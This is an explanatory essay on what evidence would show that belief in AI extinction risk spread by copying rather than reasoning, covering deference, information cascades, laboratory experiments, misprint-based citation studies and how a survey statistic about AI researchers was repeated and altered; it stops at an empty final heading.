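# What evidence would show that AI risk belief spread by copying rather than shared reasoning

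## Four ways a belief about AI risk can come to be shared

Many researchers, executives and members of the public believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control the systems they have built. Some skeptics say this belief is popular because it spreads from person to person like a fashion, and that the people who adopt it do not weigh the arguments for it. Evidence can support or undermine this explanation, but testing it is difficult because people can come to agree in several ways, most of which look alike from outside.

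### Copying, shared reasoning, outside cause and selection

**Copying** means adopting a conclusion because others hold it, without judging the reasons for it. Suppose Anders joins a software firm where everyone at lunch says AI will probably end humanity. A few months later he says so too. He has never looked at an argument for the claim, and he would have dismissed it if his colleagues had.

**Shared reasoning** means reaching a conclusion by judging the arguments or evidence for oneself, even if they came from other people. Ruth hears from a friend that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. She looks for flaws in the argument, reads two critics and finds their objections weak. She ends up worried, but would not have if the argument had been worse.

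An **outside cause** is an event or campaign that changes the beliefs of many people at once without any of them influencing another. For example, Colin and a million other people watch a television interview one evening in which a famous computer scientist warns of disaster from AI. Colin talks to none of the other viewers, but by morning many of them share his new fear.

**Selection** brings together people who are already inclined to a belief, either because they seek each other out or because someone recruits them into the same circle. Sociologists call this homophily. For example, Jo has feared runaway technology since she was fourteen, and at university she looked for a discussion group of people who felt the same. She and the rest of the group all believe in the danger, but she didn't get that belief from them.

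More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Copying and shared reasoning describe how someone comes to believe, while outside cause and selection describe why believers appear at the same time or in the same place. Colin, for example, may have weighed the scientist's reasons or merely taken his word. A real community will contain some of each, so it makes sense to ask how much of the belief each explanation accounts for.

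Agreement alone doesn't show whether people copied a belief or reasoned their way to it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. Each may have worked it out alone, or both may have heard the same radio forecast. They also imagine two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have read the same test results, had the same training or talked to each other. Shared evidence, shared background and direct conferring can all produce the same agreement, and telling them apart requires knowing the causal structure behind the reports.

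Learning that the believers talked to each other doesn't help much either. Pythagoras's theorem passes from teacher to pupil, and nearly everyone who accepts that DNA carries heredity heard it from somebody else. A chart of who told whom could look the same for a theorem and for a fad, because it doesn't show whether people examined the reasoning or only accepted the conclusion. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) illustrates this difference with two invented experts, Iris and Jill. If Iris accepts a hypothesis simply because Jill does, she has given up her autonomy. If Jill explains her reasoning and Iris examines it for herself before agreeing, Iris has kept her autonomy, although she would never have reached the conclusion without Jill. We therefore need to know whether a believer would have balked if the argument had been bad, as Ruth would have but Anders would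 not.

### Deference, the hard middle case

In deference, a person deliberately adopts the view of someone she judges better informed. Like Anders, she accepts the conclusion without assessing the reasons for it. But she has a reason to take it from this source, whereas Anders's only reason is that the people around him hold it.

Everyone has to defer to others on some questions. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the point that there can be good evidence for a claim that not everyone has, or even can have. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, cites his conclusion that being rational sometimes means accepting an authority's word passively and uncritically.

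Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) points out that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. It lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments that rival experts put forward, the agreement of further experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records. Even arguments that a novice cannot follow are of some use. If one speaker rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, she may take that as a fallible sign of who knows more.

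Someone who defers to experts about AI risk has less evidence of their reliability than a patient has when choosing a surgeon. No expert has a record of correct predictions about human extinction. Credentials in computer science are evidence of skill in building or analysing systems, but that skill may not carry over to forecasting how those systems will affect the world. Deferring can still be reasonable despite this weaker evidence.

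Deference is also hard to tell from copying. *What to Believe Now* (Alexandra, 2014), a review of a book by the philosopher David Coady, calls an expert's opinion a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces the reasons a layperson might otherwise have acted on. A person who defers may therefore be unable to defend the view, as may a person who copies. They differ in how they picked the source. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) sets out Jennifer Lackey's argument, which contrasts a parrot with someone who relies on another autonomously. Such a person assesses whether the source is reliable, watches for signs that it is wrong, and compares what it says with what she already believes. Information cascades, in which each person sensibly follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence, make deference and copying even harder to tell apart.

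Deference matters a lot to the skeptics' case, because saying that people believed those they had grounds to trust is a much milder charge than saying they followed a fashion. Evidence that fits both charges equally well supports only the milder one.

### When an observation counts as evidence

A high level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is evidence of prostate cancer because it is significantly more probable with cancer than without it (Lahno, 2014, *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*). Inflammation and benign swelling also raise the level, so a high level does not prove cancer. How far it should shift a doctor's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the first explanation against its rival by ten, while a ratio of 1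 leaves them unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies to people who believe in AI risk. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Observation about a believer | If copying | If shared reasoning | If outside cause | If selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a believing friend before believing | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Cannot name any argument for the belief | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

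Having a friend who believes is only weak evidence of copying, though it can feel like proof because copying makes it very probable. Friends also pass on arguments, so the observation has a probability of 0.90 under copying and 0.75 under shared reasoning, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio of copying to selection is exactly 1, so the observation doesn't help distinguish those two. Someone who began by giving each of the four explanations a 25% chance should raise copying to about 32%.

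The missing argument is stronger evidence against shared reasoning, with a likelihood ratio of 6. It is almost no evidence against an outside cause (1.2), since a frightening broadcast also leaves people with a fear they cannot defend. Alone, it raises the probability of copying from 25% to about 43%. The two observations together raise it to 57%, provided they are independent given each explanation. The table has no column for deference, under which a missing argument might be just as probable as under copying.

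An observation supports copying over a rival explanation only if copying makes it more probable than that rival does, so copying must be compared with each rival separately. In Lahno's two-state model, one result of a test is evidence for a hypothesis if and only if the opposite result is evidence against it. A skeptic who would count identical wording among believers as a sign of copying must therefore count varied wording as a sign, perhaps a weaker one, that they did not copy.

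### What proof of copying would change

If the skeptics are right, the number of people who believe in AI risk would be weaker evidence for it. People often treat the number of believers, especially expert believers, as a reason to take a danger seriously, and Goldman's paper contains the standard argument for when they should not. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider may learn something from hearing the guru's opinion, but learns nothing new from hearing the followers repeat it, however many there are.

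Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the event that the guru believes it, and Y the event that a follower does. By the ordinary rules of probability, the ratio for the two beliefs together splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor measures how strongly the guru's belief alone supports H. A blind follower is certain to agree with him whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1 / 1 and adds no support. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether H is true or false, also contributes a factor of 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

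A follower's agreement adds weight only if the follower is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may reach the belief independently of the guru, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the follower may hear the guru's reasons and assess them critically, thinking of objections the guru never considered and finding that they fail. This second way is shared reasoning, and the agreement still adds weight even though one person taught the other.

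Suppose the guru would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. His belief has a likelihood ratio of 4, and ten thousand blind followers don't change that. But if one pupil always agrees with him when he is right and has an even chance of catching him when he is wrong, her agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 / 0.5, raising it to 8.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. Alves and Posselt recount his example of people who believe tomorrow will be cold because a certain forecaster says so. They may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters, in which case their trust gives an outsider some evidence that he is reliable. Alexandra, who finds Coady's reply persuasive, applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took the case for human-caused warming from a few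 colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe, so a layperson should give weight to their choice.

Barnett accepts the intuition and explains its source more precisely. In his example, a student named Chad copies an exam answer from Beth after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. An outsider who learns this gains a reason to trust Beth's answer, but the reason is Chad's assessment of her. The outsider would have the same reason if Chad had vetted Beth and then missed the exam, so the copied answer adds nothing once the outsider knows about the vetting. This considerably narrows the dispute with Goldman, because a follower who can tell good sources from bad is, on average, somewhat more likely to side with a source that is right.

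For AI risk, the reply helps only to the extent that followers have that ability and use it. A thousand people who each checked a source before trusting it add a thousand small judgments of that source, but they add almost none if they trusted it because their friends did. Alexandra himself objects when Coady extends a similar defence to rumours. He notes that workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but there the hearers have a stake in the truth, several people know relevant facts, and everyone learns who is reliable. In a group that shares false beliefs, a false rumour that fits those beliefs can thrive. Belief in AI catastrophe meets the workplace conditions only in part. The stakes are extremely high, but nobody is in a position to know how things will turn out.

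Showing that believers did not copy each other would still not make each one a separate piece of evidence. Barnett imagines millions of people who sex chickens by watching how they strut, and one woman who watches how they move their heads. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When the millions say male and the woman says female, an outsider should think the two equally likely, even if the millions have never met, because they all used one method and their verdicts count as one. Likewise, if a thousand careful readers all base their fear of AI on the same argument, they share whatever flaw it has. Real readers misapply arguments and sometimes find flaws, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one verdict, though far weaker than a thousand independent ones.

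Agreement is sometimes more reliable when it is less independent. Wright observes that two people, Iris and Jill, may each know enough to rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, but may have to talk to rule out the rest.

Even if the belief spread by copying, it could still be true. To reject a claim because of how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. In Goldman's formula, a blind follower multiplies the evidence by one, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence but leaves the first believer's reasons as strong as they were. The same applies to people who dismiss AI risk because their colleagues do. Goldman concludes that when opinion divides, the weight of each camp depends on how reliable its members are and how independent they are of one another, and a small camp can outweigh a large one. Proof of copying among believers would therefore not shift the weight of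 opinion towards the skeptics until someone had also looked for copying among the skeptics.

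## What models and laboratory experiments say copying looks like

Economists have modelled how sensible people can end up copying one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred diners arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner, who has a tip for B, works out that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel, so she falls back on the initial belief and chooses A. The third diner realises that she would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

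This is an information cascade. It can happen without anyone in the queue being foolish or eager to fit in, because each diner who ignores a tip also keeps everyone behind from learning it.

### The cascade model step by step

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a version that gives exact probabilities. To apply it to AI, suppose that AI is either dangerous or safe and that everyone starts with even odds. Each person has a private hunch that is independently right 70% of the time. They take turns saying "dangerous" or "safe", and each hears what the earlier speakers said but doesn't know their hunches. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

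Suppose the danger is real. Vera speaks first and reports her hunch. Tom speaks second and can tell what her hunch was. If his own hunch agrees, he repeats what she said. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel and he tosses a coin.

| What Vera and Tom say | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "dangerous" (a correct cascade) | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.595 |
| Both say "safe" (a wrong cascade) | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.195 |
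| They disagree (no cascade) | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.210 |

Mina speaks third. If Vera and Tom disagreed, their statements cancel and she has only her own hunch to go on, as Vera did. If both said "dangerous", their statements give a likelihood ratio of 0.595 / 0.195, or about 3.05, in favour of danger. A hunch that AI is safe multiplies this by 0.3 / 0.7, which leaves odds of 1.3 to 1. She still thinks danger is 57% likely, so she says "dangerous" despite her hunch. She would have said this whichever hunch she had, so the fourth speaker learns nothing from her and faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after.

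Cascades start quickly. Each new pair of speakers has only a 21% chance of disagreeing, so the chance that ten people speak without starting a cascade is below one in 2,000. About 75% of cascades are correct (0.595 / 0.79), so a million people who agree because of a cascade are right only slightly more often than one person relying on a hunch. If they had revealed their hunches instead, the majority view of even a hundred of them would almost never be wrong. On a question as unclear as AI risk, hunches might be right only 55% of the time, and then only 57% of cascades would be correct.

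Like Goldman's blind followers, Mina and everyone after her add no evidence, although Mina reasoned correctly from what she knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues think scientific theories can spread this way too. They observe that very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and that even physicists cannot check every major theory.

### What a cascade would leave behind

In a cascade, the first few speakers decide the outcome for everyone. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows at once, even if she knows only slightly more than they do. Communities with the same evidence should then end up with different beliefs, because chance affects who speaks first in each. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of children's tonsillectomies. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions performed them half as often as the national average, and in others three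 times as often. The only explanation anyone could find was differences in local medical opinion. A similar patchwork of beliefs about AI would be weaker evidence of a cascade, because selection could also produce it.

Later speakers also have no reasons of their own for what they say. Their private hunches remain as mixed as before. In a correct cascade, about 30% of followers have a hunch against the view they express, and in a wrong one about 70% do. A good argument can also change minds, so finding that many believers in AI risk once leaned the other way would not be enough to show copying. The evidence would have to show that they changed their minds because of the number of people who accepted the argument, rather than because of the argument itself.

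A cascade should also be fragile, because it reflects only one or two people's information, however many join it. Suppose a public report that is right 60% of the time concludes that AI is safe. The odds of danger fall from 3.05 to about 2.03, and the next person with a hunch that AI is safe lowers them to 0.87, so she says "safe". The report stops the copying even though it is less reliable than any one person's hunch, and it would do so even if ten thousand people had already joined. By contrast, a custom that people maintain by punishing dissenters grows stronger as more people join. A sudden collapse of belief after minor news would therefore favour a cascade over social pressure as the explanation.

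Repeated public evidence tends to correct mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when 1,000 people choose in turn and each person's hunch is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the group ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public signal, on average, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. If belief in AI risk is a cascade that has survived many informative public tests, it is probably correct. But a new chatbot may provide little evidence about whether a later system could escape human control.

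The order in which people declared their beliefs cannot show that a cascade occurred. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, shows that if undecided people may always follow the crowd, any sequence of public choices fits the model for some set of hidden signals. Even three choices of A followed by a B would fit, because the second and third people may have followed the first, while the fourth had contrary evidence. A list of when prominent people declared their belief in AI risk has the same weakness, because nobody can see their private evidence.

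### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can know each participant's private evidence because they supply it. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used two urns with different mixes of coloured balls and picked one without telling the participants which. Each of six participants privately saw one ball drawn from that urn, then guessed aloud which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. A draw pointed to the right urn two times in three.

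Participants followed one another. Goeree and colleagues reanalysed 45 of these rounds and found that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of them, and formed but broke in 27%. Participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment with ten participants and found a lasting cascade in 62% of rounds. They also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

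Cascades are less likely to last when more people guess in turn. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 or 40 people, and an unbroken cascade appeared in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. Cascades typically formed, collapsed and formed again. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the break gave later people new information. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in more than 21% of cases, while a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time.

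Cascades were much more likely to last when private evidence was more accurate. With 20 people, they lasted in 5 of 116 sequences when draws were right five times in nine, and in 12 of 90 when draws were right two times in three. They lasted in 28 of 30 when draws were right three times in four, though that figure comes from a single session. These results suggest that if people's private evidence about AI risk is weak, a cascade about AI risk would keep breaking up.

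Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that people copy too little. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should abandon her own signal once it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. Weizsäcker calculated that when following others was the best choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, only slightly better than guessing. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that he estimated the reliability of the signals from the data although the experimenters had fixed it in advance, which can make reasonable choices look like errors. Their objection concerns how badly people do, and it is still fair to say that participants follow others only when the reward for doing so is large enough.

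These results suggest that people aren't eager to copy, but the findings may not apply to AI risk. Someone who has just seen a red ball has clear evidence and knows how reliable it is. Most people have no comparable evidence about AI, and in Banerjee's main model, a person without a signal follows someone who seems to have one. Cascades also seem to occur outside the laboratory, where the stakes are higher. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

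Even in the laboratory, identical choices don't prove that people ignored their own evidence. Economists call it a herd when everyone behaves alike but some would still switch if they saw strong enough evidence against the common choice, and a cascade when no private signal a person could receive would change her choice. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by asking participants for their beliefs as well as observing their choices. A study of AI risk would similarly need to ask believers what evidence would change their minds.

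### Converging estimates and the number of independent opinions

People also influence one another when they state a number instead of choosing between two options. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime. In groups of twelve, the students answered each of six questions five times and were paid for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw nothing. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become much more accurate.

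Groups can become more accurate as their opinions converge. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that this happened when influence was spread evenly among members, partly because people with poor first estimates revised them most. When one central person had most of the influence, the group could easily become less accurate. Convergence in opinions about AI would therefore suggest social influence, but it wouldn't show whether people had lost information or used it well.

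Opinions that move together are worth fewer independent ones. If n people are equally reliable and the average correlation between their opinions is r, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly as the group grows when people tend to make the same errors. For 100 people and r = 0.3, it gives 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding 900 people barely changes the result, because it cannot exceed 1 / r. With r = 0.05, the original 100 people would count as about 17.

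Here r has to measure how strongly people's errors are correlated, since people who agree because they are all correct are not redundant. Researchers can estimate r from people's answers to many questions whose correct answers are known. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a single question with no known answer, so any value of r for believers in AI risk is an assumption.

A high correlation between opinions would not prove copying either, because common causes can also produce it. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) traces how this happens using diagrams of cause and effect. Suppose many engineers separately read the same test result, which is right 80% of the time, and each is more likely than not to follow it. As more engineers read it, the chance that the majority is right approaches 80%, not 100%. The majority's accuracy has a similar limit in a cascade, but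 here no engineer copied another.

### When repetition makes a claim plausible

Some skeptics who call AI risk a fashion may mean a different process. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The process relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A few people talk about a danger, which makes it easier for their listeners to imagine. The listeners then talk about it too, and the danger seems more likely with each round. Activists and journalists can start the process deliberately. Some people also join in because silence or doubt would harm their reputation.

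An availability cascade should leave different traces from an information cascade. In the information cascade, Mina believes in the danger because two people who might know something said so, and hearing them repeat it would not affect her. In an availability cascade, repetition strengthens belief, so belief should rise and fall with the amount of coverage even when the coverage contains nothing new. Followers can also give reasons, because they have heard the same vivid story many times, so a believer who readily describes a machine takeover may not have evaluated the argument for it. If people join in to protect their reputations, they should express more doubt in anonymous surveys than in public.

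A frightening broadcast like the one Colin watched becomes part of an availability cascade only if its viewers then persuade others by talking about it. Coverage and belief can both rise whether or not that happens.

### Where the AI risk debate fits these models badly

In the model with 70% hunches, a cascade almost always begins within ten people, and everyone who speaks afterwards agrees. The most obvious mismatch is that researchers have argued about AI risk in public for years without reaching agreement. Selection explains long-lived camps more easily than a separate cascade in each camp does. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) suggest that someone who belongs to two groups and sees both cascades may break one of them. The camps in the AI debate constantly read and answer each other, so separate cascades should have trouble lasting.

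The 1992 model covers people who see only what others chose, but people in this debate also give reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see the evidence behind others' choices, they eventually settle on the right answer. That result requires each person to add new evidence, however, and a hundred essays that repeat one argument about machines resisting shutdown add very little. Giving reasons in public therefore makes a pure cascade less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the debate will reach the truth.

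Many participants state a p(doom), their probability of catastrophe, instead of a yes or no. This should weaken a cascade too, because a move from 10% to 8% can reveal contrary evidence too weak to change a yes to a no. Banerjee shows that herding disappears in a model where people state their best estimate of a number and each estimate reveals all the evidence behind it. The Zurich students' estimates show that real people are less careful with numbers than the people in this model.

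Rewards also affect how much people copy. Banerjee finds that a larger prize for being first to the right answer, as in academic research, reduces herding but doesn't eliminate it unless the prize is very large. Hung and Plott instead rewarded agreement in their experiment, as friends and employers can. AI researchers face both kinds of incentive.

Finally, some people say that they defer to others about AI, and a survey has asked them to whom. In the model, Mina ignores her hunch because Tom's statement might reflect evidence of his own. If Tom said that he was only following Vera, Mina would no longer be bound to repeat their view. If he added that his own hunch was that AI is safe, she would know that the first two hunches cancelled and would rely on her own. If he didn't reveal his hunch, she would have only Vera's opinion to weigh against hers.

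## Shared wording and copied mistakes

Few people will say that they are only repeating someone else, but their writing sometimes shows it, especially when it repeats a mistake. If two pupils both write that Napoleon died in 1821, the correct year, their teacher learns almost nothing about whether they copied, because both may have known it. But if both write 1832, she will suspect that one copied the other or that they used the same inaccurate book.

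The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shared feature favours copying over independent writing. Suppose a certain mistake arises independently in one text out of 1,000. Someone who copies a passage containing it will repeat it unless she corrects it, so its probability under copying is at most 1. Finding the mistake in a second text therefore favours copying by up to 1 / 0.001, or 1,000 to 1. A technical term that 80% of independent writers would use favours copying by at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 to 1. Even ten such terms, each independent of the others, would favour copying by at most about 9 to 1.

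The figure of 1,000 to 1 applies to two texts chosen in advance. Someone who searches 5,000 texts for the mistake should expect to find about five writers who made it on their own. A shared mistake also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether the writer copied a belief along with the sentence. Ruth could copy a wrong date from an essay and still have examined its arguments closely.

### Misprints and citation networks

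In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Of the 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

"Read Before You Cite!" puts the chance of accidentally repeating a misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is too low, because changing one digit of a four-digit number can produce only 36 wrong numbers. The paper's conclusion that misprints were copied still holds, because new misprints are rare. Only about one citation in 96 introduced one, so even if all 36 errors are equally likely, a particular wrong number should turn up by chance about once in 3,400 citations. That is too rare to explain why 78 citations contain the same misprint.

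To estimate the share of readers, Simkin and Roychowdhury began with the 151 people (196 − 45) who repeated a misprint that someone else had already made. These people must have copied the reference. If the other 45 all read the paper, the share of readers is 45 / 196, or 23%. But some of the 45 may have made a new misprint while copying, so the two researchers built a model. Each new citer finds the paper in an existing reference list, reads it with probability R and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the citer may introduce a new misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D distinct misprints, the model gives

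R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

which comes to 22%. A version that starts from one correct citation and lets errors build up gives 17%, so they settled on about 20%.

Someone who copied a reference may have read the paper years ago and copied only to save effort. In a later popular article, *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously rule this out, but argue that not having read the paper is the simplest explanation. Similarly, a copied sentence about AI shows where the writer got the sentence, but not how much thought she gave to the subject.

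In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used as support. Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data in favour of the claim. Six others reported data that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. The same laboratory had also written two of the six neglected papers, so hostility to a rival laboratory doesn't explain the imbalance.

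The claim spread mostly through papers that contained no new data. Greenberg counted the chains of citations between papers, and 63% ran through a single review article. Later papers also stated some claims with more certainty than the papers they cited. One paper said that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations that supported this point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't mention it.

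Stating a source's hypothesis as fact, or giving a citation that doesn't lead to support for the claim, suggests that the writer did not check the source. Greenberg says the belief he studied may be an information cascade. But he allows that many authors may not have known about the contrary data, and that researchers often repeat a claim because they trust their colleagues' expertise, which would be deference. The citations alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true.

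### The history of "half of AI researchers"

A widely repeated statistic is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The research group invited about 4,271 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. One question asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. Another random group answered a broader version about "future AI advances", and their median was 5%. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that 162 people answered the question about control and 81 of them gave 10% or more.

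Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, used the figure in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma", which The Singju Post transcribed. Raskin also cited the survey in an NBC interview, and the presenter Lester Holt described its result, according to a transcript in *Video Link*. In March 2023 Harris and Raskin repeated the figure in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*). A month later the physicist Max Tegmark used it in TIME, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*.

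| Version | Whose view | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, control question | Half of the 162 who answered | Human inability to control AI | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Talk by Harris and Raskin | Half of AI researchers | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| NBC interview | Nearly half of AI researchers in a survey | AI | An extremely bad outcome like extinction |
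| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" academics and researchers | Future AI systems | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | AI | Extinction |

None of the four later versions gives the response rate or the number of people who answered the question. The talk kept the phrase about inability to control AI, so it must come from the control question. But it left out disempowerment, which people could survive, and attributed the answers to AI researchers in general rather than to those who responded.

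Holt's wording fits a different question in the same survey, on which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". "Nearly half" and "extremely bad outcome" match this result much better than they match the talk. Raskin or someone who prepared the programme had probably gone back to the survey, like someone citing a paper who checks the original and so avoids copying a misprint.

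Harari and colleagues put disempowerment back but left out the failure of control, which made the question broader. The people who answered the broader question gave a median of 5%, even though anyone who sees a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control must see at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI. Harari and colleagues also wrote that the survey asked over 700 people, when it had asked about 4,271, and placed them "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at conferences.

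In April 2023 a column in Stuff, a technology magazine, quoted the essay's sentence and described a survey of 700 academics and researchers. The column clearly copied the essay's mistake. The columnist named the source, so showing this doesn't require a likelihood ratio.

It is harder to tell whether Tegmark copied his sentence, which Futurism quoted in its own coverage. He may have taken it from Harris, or he may have read the survey and shortened the result himself. Writers who report a poll often turn "half of those who answered" into "half of researchers", so two writers can easily make this error independently. In the next survey, half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more, and journalists simplified this in different ways. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat,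 while Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrote that researchers overall put the odds at around 5%. The different wording suggests that the two outlets simplified the result separately.

The comparison used with the statistic is more distinctive. The same question appears in the talk, the NBC interview and the essay: would you board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing? Harris and Raskin were behind all three, so although different writers would be unlikely to come up with this comparison independently, its repetition shows two people campaigning rather than a belief spreading among many. The repetition could still have started an availability cascade among their audience.

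Sundin rightly objected to the statistic in the New York Times but wrongly claimed that the control question had a response rate of 4%. He divided 162 by 4,271, which counts respondents who never saw the question as having refused to answer it. Grace (2025), who leads the survey, explains in *FAQ* that it assigns many questions to random groups of respondents. In the 2023 survey, on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. A fair study would also check whether skeptics have repeated the 4% figure, since that would be a copied mistake too.

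This history is good evidence that writers passed on a statistic without checking it closely, but poor evidence about how they came to fear AI. Tegmark, for example, had been warning about AI for years before the survey, so he didn't get his belief from it. Some readers may have become worried because half of AI researchers seemed worried, but those readers were deferring to experts, based on an inaccurate report of what the experts thought.

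### What shared jargon can show

Believers in AI risk also share a vocabulary that can sound to an outsider like the language of a sect. They talk about p(doom) and instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all try to get some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Many use the example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world to do it.

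Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who have read about AI risk use the term "instrumental convergence", and only 1% of other people do. Someone's use of the term would then be strong evidence that they had read about AI risk, with a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1. But if careful and careless readers are equally likely to pick up the term, its use doesn't favour copying over shared reasoning. Similarly, biologists all say "natural selection", but that doesn't show that they accepted the theory without looking at the evidence.

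People who reject the arguments for AI risk use the same words as people who accept them. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, put his p(doom) below 1% in a post that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites. That paper also surveyed AI experts on their familiarity with safety terms. People can also consider the idea without knowing the jargon. The AI Impacts survey explained in ordinary language why a machine would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and asked respondents whether this was an important problem.

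Jargon would be stronger evidence if people misused it in the same way. Someone who thinks "instrumental convergence" means that all AI systems will end up alike has picked up the term without the argument. If that misunderstanding were rare and then appeared throughout one group, it would suggest copying, as the wrong page number does.

### Comparing reasons instead of words

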